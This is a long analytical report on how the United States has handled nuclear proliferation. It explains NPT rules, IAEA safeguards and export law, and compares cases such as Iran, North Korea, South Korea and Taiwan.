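# United States Responses to Nuclear Proliferation by Allies and Adversaries

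## The rules on nuclear spread and the cases compared

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to more states. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, and since 1945 it has tried, with varying effort, to keep other states from acquiring them. Nine states now have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 20 to 25. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, attributes the low number to several causes, including a widely shared norm against nuclear weapons, cooperation between the major powers, American promises to defend allies and occasional American pressure. In his account, that pressure ended undeclared programs in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s.

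The United States did not press every friendly government in the same way. Israel, India and Pakistan kept their nuclear weapons and, for long periods, good relations with Washington. Comparing these cases requires some knowledge of physics and law, because most of the disputes were about particular equipment and what the rules allowed a state to do with it.

### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is producing the material that explodes. A state can use highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

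Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that a weapon needs, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains that this is now usually done in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each remove a little of the heavier isotope. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), an ordinary power reactor uses uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90 percent or more. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and enough of it could be used in a weapon. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators reconfigure it.

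A state with a stock of reactor fuel and its own centrifuges has already done most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material, even though reactor fuel is only about 4 percent uranium-235 and bomb material is about 90 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. An enrichment plant has to remove about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 4 percent, but only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the proportions are roughly right.

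Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the used fuel. This separation is easier than enrichment, but the used fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Weapon designers prefer plutonium from fuel that has spent only a short time in the reactor. Reactors that use heavy water or graphite are well suited to producing it, and operators can refuel some of them without shutting them down.

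A nuclear weapon requires only a small amount of fissile material. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) cites an official American figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium for one device, which makes a ball about 7.4 centimeters across. For highly enriched uranium, it gives an unofficial and unverified estimate of 12 kilograms. The paper also compares how easily a state can hide each route. Satellites can identify a reactor by its cooling towers and waste heat, while an enrichment hall is compact and gives off little. But building an enrichment hall requires buying vacuum parts and special corrosion-resistant materials, and those purchases can be traced.

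Grape and colleagues looked at ten states to find out why each chose its route. Foreign suppliers explained much more than uranium deposits, secrecy and the planned missiles or aircraft, which explained little. France provided Israel's reactor and its plutonium separation plant. Canada provided the reactor from which India took its first weapons-grade plutonium. Pakistan started on plutonium, with a Canadian reactor and French help with reprocessing, and shifted to uranium after the metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge information from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan's network later passed the technology to North Korea and Iran. Several of these suppliers were American allies, so Washington could sometimes stop a program by pressuring the supplier. The United States also supplied research reactors running on highly enriched uranium to Iran and South Africa, and it helped India with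 reprocessing.

### What the NPT asks of whom

The main international rule is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

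Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, or seeking help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for it.

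The treaty's wording leaves several gaps that matter for American policy. Article I bans assistance only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so it does not cover technical help to France, which had tested a bomb in 1960. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. A member can therefore build either kind of plant under inspection and come close to having bomb material without an obvious breach. The treaty also leaves room for submarine reactors. They are a military but non-explosive use of nuclear material, so Article II does not forbid them, and the inspection duty in Article III covers only peaceful activities.

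The treaty also binds only its members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they broke no NPT promise by building weapons. Members may leave on three months' notice if they decide that "extraordinary events" have endangered their supreme interests, as North Korea did in 2003. The text contains no penalties. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the conference that reviews the treaty every five years ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, for the third time running, after a dispute over language on Iran. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force despite these failures to agree.

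### What inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Its agreement with each state determines what it may inspect. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* states that non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in the country; 182 states had such agreements by May 2023. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection. In India, Pakistan and Israel, the agency may inspect only the items listed in a specific agreement, so an unlisted reactor can produce plutonium for weapons without breaking any safeguards rule.

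IAEA inspectors compare a state's accounts with what they find in its plants. Their threshold is the "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains how this threshold determines the inspection schedule, since inspectors must visit often enough that a state cannot divert a significant quantity between visits. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and because the agency is chronically short of money, the choice of threshold is political as well as technical.

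This kind of accounting covers only what a state declares. Iraq was an NPT member under safeguards when it ran a large secret enrichment program, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA's board approved the model for the Additional Protocol in 1997. This voluntary agreement gives inspectors wider access and more information so that they can look for undeclared activity. As of 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA.

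Safeguards can alert governments to a possible violation, but they cannot physically prevent one. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year. The material was enriched to up to 60 percent and amounted to roughly ten significant quantities. The agency's board ordered Iran to declare its stocks and let inspectors verify them, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). If a state refuses, the board can refer it to the UN Security Council, and enforcement then depends on what governments are willing to do.

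### What American law and the suppliers add

The United States also sets its own conditions. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement, usually called a 123 agreement, before American companies can export reactors, major reactor parts or certain nuclear material to a country. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) describes the procedure. The president must determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and pose no unreasonable risk to it. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review the text. An agreement that meets all the Act's conditions takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents in practice need two-thirds of both houses. If the president has exempted an agreement from one of the conditions,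 it takes effect only if Congress votes for it.

Section 123 does not require the partner to give up enrichment or reprocessing. The United States has asked only some buyers to promise this, and the strictest version of the promise, which adds the Additional Protocol, is called the "gold standard". A foreign company whose reactor contains American-origin technology may also need U.S. consent to sell the reactor to a third country.

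Congress tightened the export rules in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, which required buyers of major American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Other statutes cut off aid to states that trade in enrichment or reprocessing equipment or that test a bomb, though many let the president waive the penalty.

One country's export law does little if the buyer can go elsewhere. India had labeled the plutonium from its Canadian reactor "peaceful" and used it in a test explosion in 1974, and the exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members follow common guidelines with two control lists, one for items made specifically for nuclear use and one for "dual-use" goods that also have industrial uses. Each government applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licenses, and the group changes them by consensus.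 Scheinman counts it as a success of American diplomacy that the multilateral standards came into line with the 1978 Act. This took until 1992, when the group made safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities a condition of supply. The NPT requires exporters only to ensure that safeguards cover the particular material they sell or that the buyer produces with their equipment. The stricter standard shut India out of most nuclear trade until the group exempted it in 2008.

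### Allies, partners and adversaries

None of these rules mentions friendship with the United States. To see whether friendship made a difference, this report sorts states into three groups. An ally has a formal American defense commitment. A partner is friendly but has no such commitment. An adversary is a state that Washington treats as hostile. Because relationships change, the report classifies each state by its relationship with the United States when Washington discovered its program.

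South Korea was an ally, with a mutual defense treaty from 1953 and American troops on its soil. Taiwan had a similar treaty from 1954, but the United States ended it on 1 January 1980 after recognizing the government in Beijing, so Taiwan was a partner rather than a treaty ally when it came under American pressure in the late 1980s. France belonged to NATO. Israel had no defense treaty when American officials identified its reactor in 1960, and it then bought its main weapons from France.

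Pakistan is harder to classify, but "partner" is the closest fit. It joined two American-backed Cold War pacts in the 1950s and signed a cooperation agreement with Washington in 1959. However, it left the first pact in 1973 and the second in 1979, and the United States had never accepted a duty to defend it against India. India was nonaligned in 1974, meaning it belonged to neither Cold War bloc, although it had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. It became an American partner only later. Iran was a partner under the shah and became an adversary after the 1979 revolution.

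A defense treaty reduces the protected state's need for a bomb and gives Washington something it can threaten to withdraw. Japan has both enrichment and reprocessing plants and could overcome the technical barriers to a weapon fairly easily. Scheinman regards its treaty with the United States as one of the main political barriers, which could weaken if Tokyo came to doubt the American commitment. Threatening to withdraw a treaty is therefore risky, because a state that expects to lose its protector has more reason to want its own weapons. Washington has no such guarantee to withdraw from a partner without a defense treaty, but it can withhold arms, aid or fuel.

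### Five questions for each case

The cases are easier to compare if we ask the same questions of each. The first is what Washington knew and when. A government that learns of a reprocessing plant when it has only been contracted for has options that disappear once the plant has separated enough plutonium for a bomb. The second is what the law required at the time, which was quite different for South Korea, a full NPT member from 1975, than for Israel. American statutes complicate the legal question because some sanctions depend on a presidential finding, and a president who wants to continue aid has a reason not to make one.

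The next step is to compare the leverage the United States had, over the state itself or over its suppliers, with how it used that leverage. If it used less than it had, that can be evidence of a choice, provided that officials knew enough in time to act.

The last question, what followed the American response, is the hardest to interpret because programs also end for domestic reasons. Brazil and Argentina gave up their presumed weapons programs after each moved from military to civilian rule, and South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending. There are so few cases that a single one can shift a general conclusion. Scholars also disagree about whether American choices followed a steady strategy or the politics of the moment.

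The table includes the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Australia, which have no known weapons programs, because the terms on which Washington offers them nuclear technology raise the same question of unequal treatment.

| State | Relation to Washington | American response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Ally | Pressure, including threats to withdraw protection | Gave up its program |
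| Taiwan | Ally until 1980, then partner | Repeated pressure | Program ended in 1988 |
| France | Ally | Early reluctance, then secret technical help from the 1970s | Improved its arsenal |
| Israel | Partner | Secret understanding in 1969 | Undeclared arsenal |
| Pakistan | Partner | Sanctions, waivers, aid cut-off in 1990 | Tested in 1998 |
| India | Nonaligned in 1974, partner by 2008 | Fuel cut-off, later an exemption | Kept its arsenal and regained nuclear trade |
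| United Arab Emirates | Partner | 2009 agreement barring enrichment and reprocessing | Power reactors, no enrichment |
| Saudi Arabia | Partner | Long dispute over terms; agreement signed in July 2026 | No power reactors yet |
| Australia | Ally | Promise of nuclear-powered submarines | First delivery due in the 2030s |
| North Korea | Adversary | Talks and sanctions | Left the NPT in 2003, tested in 2006 |
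| Iraq | Adversary by 1990 | War, inspections and sanctions | Program dismantled after 1991 |
| Iran | Partner until 1979, then adversary | Sanctions, a 2015 agreement, bombing from 2025 | No known weapon; enriched uranium unverified |

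## How Washington treats adversaries: referral, sanctions and force

The main adversary cases are Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran. They provide a baseline for judging whether Washington treated friendly states leniently. The usual order of escalation is a finding by the IAEA, a report to the UN Security Council, sanctions, sabotage and attack, although few cases have followed the whole sequence.

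### From a finding to sanctions

Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, sets out the formal procedure in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. Inspectors report a violation to the agency's director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can then formally find the state in "non-compliance" and tell it to correct the problem. The agency's statute requires the Board to report any such finding to the Security Council but sets no deadline, which leaves room for bargaining. The United States has one vote on the Board and a veto on the Council, so it can block Council sanctions alone but needs other governments to impose them.

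A report to the Council does not have to lead to punishment. Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had run a secret weapons program, much of it supplied by A.Q. Khan's network. The Board found Libya non-compliant in March 2004, but reported this to the Council "for information purposes only" and praised Libya for cooperating. The following month Washington stopped applying its main sanctions law to Libya, and in 2006 it removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, in 2011, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

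North Korea's case reached the UN Security Council in 1993, after inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none over the nuclear program until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Iraq was already under UN sanctions for invading Kuwait in 1990 when inspectors learned the extent of its nuclear program. After Iraq's defeat, the 1991 ceasefire terms tied sanctions relief to disarmament. Inspectors dismantled the program using powers they would not have had without that defeat.

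Iran's case went through the stages more slowly. An Iranian exile group exposed secret nuclear sites in August 2002. American officials already knew about at least some of this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and the Board held off reporting it to the Council. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. The Board found it non-compliant that September but did not report it to the Council until February 2006, after Iran had announced that it would restart centrifuge research. The Council passed six resolutions by 2010, four of which imposed restrictions. They also ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, which the NPT does not forbid.

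### Sabotage and attack

Governments rarely admit to sabotage, so the evidence is thinner here. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Sabotage can make inspection harder. In June 2021 an attack on an Iranian workshop that made centrifuge parts destroyed some of the IAEA's monitoring equipment. Iran then kept inspectors out of the workshop, and according to the Congressional Research Service the agency did not install replacement cameras until December.

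The United States has rarely used open attack, even against adversaries. *The Reputation for Restraint* (Bélanger, 2018) counts only two peacetime American strikes on states seeking nuclear weapons up to that year, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American officials considered attacking China's program in the 1960s and North Korea's in 1994 but decided against both. The invasion of Iraq rested on a mistake, since investigators later found that Iraq had not rebuilt its nuclear program.

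Bélanger concludes that Washington reserves preventive attacks for adversaries but rarely attacks even them. He attributes this to arguments inside the government, where officials who oppose a strike cite the other state's past restraint as evidence that it would be manageable even if it had a nuclear bomb.

### Two bargains and a war

The United States has also offered adversaries substantial deals. In 1994, months after preparing plans to bomb North Korea's Yongbyon reactor complex, the Clinton administration signed the Agreed Framework with Pyongyang. North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons plutonium, plus 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The freeze lasted until 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of running a secret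 enrichment program and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the NPT.

The 2015 deal with Iran (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) let an adversary keep enriching uranium. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, limit its stockpile to 300 kilograms and accept closer inspections. It also disabled the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium well suited to weapons. In exchange, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. The Congressional Research Service states that Iran complied. President Trump nevertheless withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, ended the extra inspections in 2021 and then enriched uranium to 60 percent.

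Washington also lost some of its leverage at the UN by withdrawing. The JCPOA had a "snapback" rule under which any participant could report a serious violation, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Each permanent member could veto that vote, so one government could restore the sanctions alone. The Trump administration tried to use the rule in 2020, but the Council's president replied that the United States could not because it had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, used the rule to restore the sanctions in September 2025.

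By June 2025 the order of escalation had broken down. On 12 June the Board again found Iran non-compliant, this time over unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites. It postponed a report to the Council, and the American and European governments called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran to cooperate. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 21 June. Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *War in the Middle East*, points out that nobody can know whether Iran would have cooperated, but that the timing allows it to argue that it had little chance to do so.

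The strikes severely damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended inspectors' access to them, which is why the IAEA cannot account for the 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, but that access mostly ended when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating. President Trump cited Iran's nuclear ambitions, but Mukhatzhanova found that the new attacks hit few nuclear sites and that there had been no sign of Iran significantly rebuilding its program. The targets were mainly military sites and Iran's leaders. The war killed thousands of people across the Middle East, including Iran's top leaders, according to *Iran and US reach a tentative deal to end the war* (Gambrell and Becatoros, 2026).

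After a ceasefire on 8 April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium while Washington waived sanctions and let it sell oil immediately. Negotiators had 60 days to settle the rest of the nuclear dispute but missed the 17 August deadline. In early December the Strait of Hormuz was still closed and the American naval blockade of Iran still in place, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Iran's foreign minister said on 5 December that the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks.

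Qatar has drafted an interim deal to restart talks between the United States and Iran. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen Iranian money, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites. Iran would then reopen the strait, and nuclear talks would follow. Washington objects to Iran's arrangement with Oman for the strait. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the two sides had no direct talks planned, mainly because of Iranian preconditions. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

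### South Korea and Iran before the same Board

In November 2004 the IAEA's Board considered the cases of South Korea, an American ally, and Iran, an adversary, both of which had hidden nuclear work. The Board never made a formal finding against South Korea. Comparing the two cases shows how much of the difference in their treatment came from what each state had done.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes several sets of undeclared experiments. In early 2000 scientists at a government institute used lasers to produce 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10 percent and a peak of 77 percent. In 1982 other scientists studied plutonium separation by dissolving a small batch of irradiated fuel that contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium. South Korea also made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the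 1980s. Seoul said the government had neither known of the experiments nor approved them.

South Korea's plutonium came to less than one ten-thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms, and the laser product held about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, roughly a millionth of the 25-kilogram threshold. Iran's secret experiments had not produced enough material for a bomb either. Goldschmidt reports that Iran tested centrifuges with 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and used about 400 kilograms each of two other uranium compounds. The largest factual difference between the cases is that Iran was also building an enrichment plant at Natanz for some 50,000 centrifuges, whereas South Korea had laboratory equipment that it had already taken apart.

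The South Korean and Iranian cases were similar in duration. South Korea's reporting failures ran from 1982 to 2000, and Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret since about 1985.

South Korea was cooperating well with the IAEA by late 2004, but had cooperated poorly before that. Inspectors found traces of plutonium at the Seoul reactor site in 1997, and the government did not admit to the plutonium experiment until March 2004. It had told the IAEA in 1983 that the dissolved fuel was a discarded assembly that had never been in a reactor. It twice refused to let inspectors visit its laser center, in December 2002 and April 2003, and kept insisting that the laser program used no nuclear material. Seoul disclosed the laser enrichment in August 2004, in the first declaration that its new Additional Protocol required. That declaration was incomplete. Inspectors uncovered some of the work on uranium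 metal, and Seoul declared a small chemical enrichment experiment only in October, after the agency asked about it. But from August on, Seoul let inspectors interview the scientists, take samples and seal the equipment.

The Board closed its discussion on 26 November 2004. In a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004), its chair called South Korea's failures a matter of "serious concern" but noted the small quantities and welcomed the country's corrective steps. The Board had not yet made a finding against Iran either, and Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) point out that it took more than two years to do so. It had given both governments time to put things right, and Iran then resumed the work it had promised to suspend. Iran's conduct therefore explains most of why it came under UN sanctions and South Korea did not.

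Goldschmidt regards South Korea's violations as clear non-compliance, and thinks the Board should have reported them for information only, as it had with Libya. He gives two political reasons why the Board made no finding at all. South Korea was taking part in the six-country talks on North Korea's weapons, and a finding against it would have been embarrassing when the Board had made none against Iran, whose violations were much more serious. Three months later the Board was equally lenient with Egypt, an American partner that had failed to declare uranium imports and irradiation experiments. Goldschmidt does accept one relevant difference, which is that inspectors saw no sign of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt, while in Iran a military purpose was plausible.

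A harsher critique in Global Issues' *POLITICS* (2009) accuses the IAEA of a double standard, arguing that South Korea had enriched uranium to a level useful only for weapons and Iran at that time had not. South Korea did reach 77 percent enrichment, but this was a peak reading in a laboratory test that yielded milligrams, so it is weak evidence of a weapons program. The same article reports that some American officials wanted the Board to refer South Korea because this would set a precedent for Iran. If so, Washington was not simply protecting its ally. South Korea avoided a formal finding, which would have set a precedent for other friendly states but probably would not have led to sanctions, since Libya had admitted to far worse and faced none.

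### Who gets sanctioned or attacked

Statistical studies cover many more cases, though in less detail. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* examines the years 1957 to 2001. Each of its roughly 30,000 observations pairs a country that had nuclear weapons or a program to build them with another country that might have punished it in that year. The second country threatened or imposed sanctions on strategic goods in only 0.6 percent of observations, and considered or carried out an attack on nuclear facilities in 0.1 percent.

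Converted into odds, Kaplow's estimates imply that an ongoing conflict between two countries roughly tripled the odds of sanctions but multiplied the odds that an attack was considered by about 70 to 100. Other things being equal, NPT members had four to eight times non-members' odds of facing sanctions, which is consistent with the idea that governments punish broken promises more readily than programs outside the treaty. But Kaplow's main finding is that countries that had joined more of the wider set of nuclear agreements faced less punishment. He argues that other governments read those memberships as a sign of moderate intentions.

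Kaplow took his data on attacks from the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, whose 2010 study covered 1941 to 2000. They found that countries were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if they had fought its owner before, if their foreign policy interests diverged and if the owner was highly autocratic. Such results rest on few cases, because their list contains only 15 pairs of countries since 1957 in which one considered or launched an attack on the other's facilities. When Kaplow counted only attacks that were carried out, his main results were no longer statistically significant.

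There is only limited evidence that alliances protect states from punishment. In two of Kaplow's eight models, having a nuclear-armed ally reduced the odds of punishment, by about 40 percent for sanctions and 75 percent for an attack being considered. In the other six, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Similar voting at the UN, a rough measure of shared interests, was associated with less punishment in all eight. His data cover every possible punisher, so they do not isolate American behavior. They also leave out private pressure, such as threats to withdraw troops, which Washington used against South Korea in the 1970s.

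## Threatening to withdraw protection: South Korea and Taiwan

American allies usually depend on the United States for more than a treaty commitment. In the mid-1970s, South Korea relied on it for about 40,000 troops, much of its trade and foreign credit, and the loans and fuel for its nuclear power plants. An American general also commanded South Korea's armed forces. If Washington discovered a secret weapons program in such a country, it could threaten to withdraw any of these. It also had to promise to keep providing them if the program stopped, because a government that expects to lose its protection either way has no reason to comply.

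The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy built a theory on this pairing of threat and promise. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), he argues that reassurance alone may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking a bomb, contrary to an older view that a strong security guarantee removes the need for one. An ally in a dangerous region cannot be sure that its protector will still be willing to fight for it in 20 years, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and the bomb. According to Gerzhoy, 12 of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. He argues that threats of abandonment succeed when the ally depends heavily on its protector's forces.

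Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969. It hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops, and its own soldiers had physical access to American nuclear weapons under a NATO scheme, yet its leaders still explored getting a bomb. Gerzhoy concludes that American threats and assurances made them back down. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the case convincing but thinks the theory leaves unclear how much reassurance an ally needs. West German interest revived in the 1960s, for example, when President Johnson dropped a plan for a nuclear force shared among NATO members. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, argues that domestic politics explains West Germany's acceptance of the NPT better than American pressure does. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 under a new chancellor, Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc.

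### South Korea, 1970 to 1978

South Korea's nuclear weapons program followed an American troop withdrawal. President Park Chung-hee had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam, and his government assumed that this would keep American troops in Korea at least until that war ended. But President Nixon wanted Asian allies to take on more of their own defense, and in March 1970 he decided to remove one of the two American divisions in Korea by the middle of 1971, cutting the American force from 61,000 to 40,000. Park called the news a "profound shock". In August, Vice President Spiro Agnew announced in Seoul that the remaining troops would leave within five years.

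That month Park's government set up two agencies to develop arms and consider whether to build nuclear weapons. A weapons program called Project 890 began in 1972. Lanoszka argues that the troop cut caused it. He concedes that there is no direct evidence, and he relies largely on the timing. North Korea had been a serious threat for years and had sent commandos to kill Park in 1968, but Park did not respond with a nuclear program. The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea stayed the same while the number of troops fell by a third. Lanoszka concludes that allies judge an American guarantee mainly by the soldiers on their territory.

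South Korea had little nuclear equipment of its own, so it sought suppliers abroad. By 1974 it had a contract with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles to design a reprocessing plant. The Belgian company Belgonucléaire was to help it make reactor fuel containing plutonium. South Korea also arranged to import a heavy-water research reactor from Canada, of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Together, the Canadian reactor and the French plant would have enabled Park to produce plutonium for bombs.

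American officials found out about South Korea's nuclear weapons program early, when the country had signed contracts but had not yet built a reprocessing plant. A State Department paper of October 1974 did not mention a weapons program, but in December the embassy in Seoul cabled that evidence was accumulating that South Korea had decided to start one. By 28 February 1975 the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, agreed and warned that the program would have a "decidedly destabilizing effect". A later CIA review found that a group of physicists, helped by an explosives technician, had been designing a weapon since late 1972.

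President Ford's administration approached the suppliers as well as Seoul. Canada, already criticized for its part in India's test, dropped the research reactor. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 under American pressure, but this did not settle the dispute over the French plant, because the NPT permits reprocessing under inspection.

Park's government at first refused to cancel the French contract. The Ford administration then threatened to block loans from the Export-Import Bank, the American export credit agency, for South Korea's second power reactor, Kori 2, and for later plants. Ambassador Richard Sneider reported in a cable that he had asked a South Korean official whether Seoul was ready to risk American technology and financing. He added that the wider "vital partnership," including security, was also at stake. Seoul gave up the French plant in January 1976, and France agreed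 to withdraw. The Belgian company ended its contract in November 1977.

The threat to the power reactors was serious. South Korea had industrialized so fast that the imported share of its energy rose from less than 10 percent to more than 50 percent by the early 1970s, and it was counting on nuclear power to reduce its need for oil. American reactors suited it best, and the United States supplied most of the enriched uranium they ran on. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian nuclear programs in general can bring countries closer to a bomb, but also attract monitoring and give foreign suppliers something to cut off.

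Washington combined these threats with reassurance. Ford had told Park in November 1974 that American troops would stay. When the Defense Department proposed further changes to the forces in Korea, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger advised against them because they would send the wrong signal to both Korean governments. The United States also offered South Korea more advanced weapons. These promises mattered more after April 1975, when South Vietnam fell and American credibility in Asia was very low. South Korean leaders made clear that their future restraint would depend on the American commitment.

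In the exchanges Lanoszka describes, American officials never plainly threatened to end the alliance. They came closest in May 1976, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that Washington might review "the entire spectrum" of its relations with Seoul. Lanoszka considers this too vague to count as a threat to abandon the country. Seoul had also given up the French plant four months earlier, so Rumsfeld's statement cannot explain that decision, though it may have discouraged a new attempt.

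President Carter then weakened the reassurance. He had campaigned on withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea, and he announced the withdrawal in 1977. In the middle of that year, a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that his country might not need its own weapons if it came under the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. This baffled the ambassador, because the United States already kept nuclear weapons in South Korea to defend it. Carter later dropped the withdrawal plan. Some observers suspect that the plan prompted new secret weapons work, but the evidence is unclear. South Korean scientists did carry out the undeclared plutonium experiment of 1982, but on a tiny scale.

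### Taiwan, 1973 to 1988

Taiwan's program lasted longer than South Korea's and was harder to stop. It began in the late 1960s, after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 1969 Taiwan bought a Canadian heavy-water research reactor similar to India's, and the reactor started running in 1973. It could produce enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year, but Taiwan still needed a reprocessing plant to extract it.

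Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970. When Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations the following year, Taiwan also lost its place in the IAEA. Inspections continued under an arrangement that involved the United States, so Washington could follow Taiwan's nuclear work unusually closely. The CIA produced a special estimate of Taiwan's weapons capabilities and intentions in November 1972, before the reactor was running.

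In 1973 Taiwan tried to buy a reprocessing plant in Western Europe, and the United States objected. That October a State Department memorandum discussed sending a nuclear study group to the island. On 23 November the embassy in Taipei cabled that Taiwan's foreign minister had reaffirmed a decision not to acquire one. Taiwanese scientists kept working on reprocessing in a laboratory at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, the military-linked center that ran the Canadian reactor.

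By 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing fuel. On 4 September the State Department cabled its embassy about Taiwan's nuclear intentions, and the ambassador raised the matter with the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo. Taiwan promised that month to give up all reprocessing work. President Ford said publicly in October that the United States had forced both Taiwan and South Korea to cancel their reprocessing plans. But Washington was not fully satisfied with Taiwan's promise, and on 30 December the embassy cabled about a visit by an American nuclear team.

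The Carter administration made much more detailed demands in 1977. It required Taiwan to close the reprocessing laboratory, stop other work useful for weapons and accept American checks on its nuclear research. Taiwan needed American weapons for its armed forces and would need American fuel for its power plants, the first of which was nearly finished. Taiwan complied and shut down the research reactor, but later restarted it. In 1978 American officials confronted Taiwan again, this time over suspected enrichment research.

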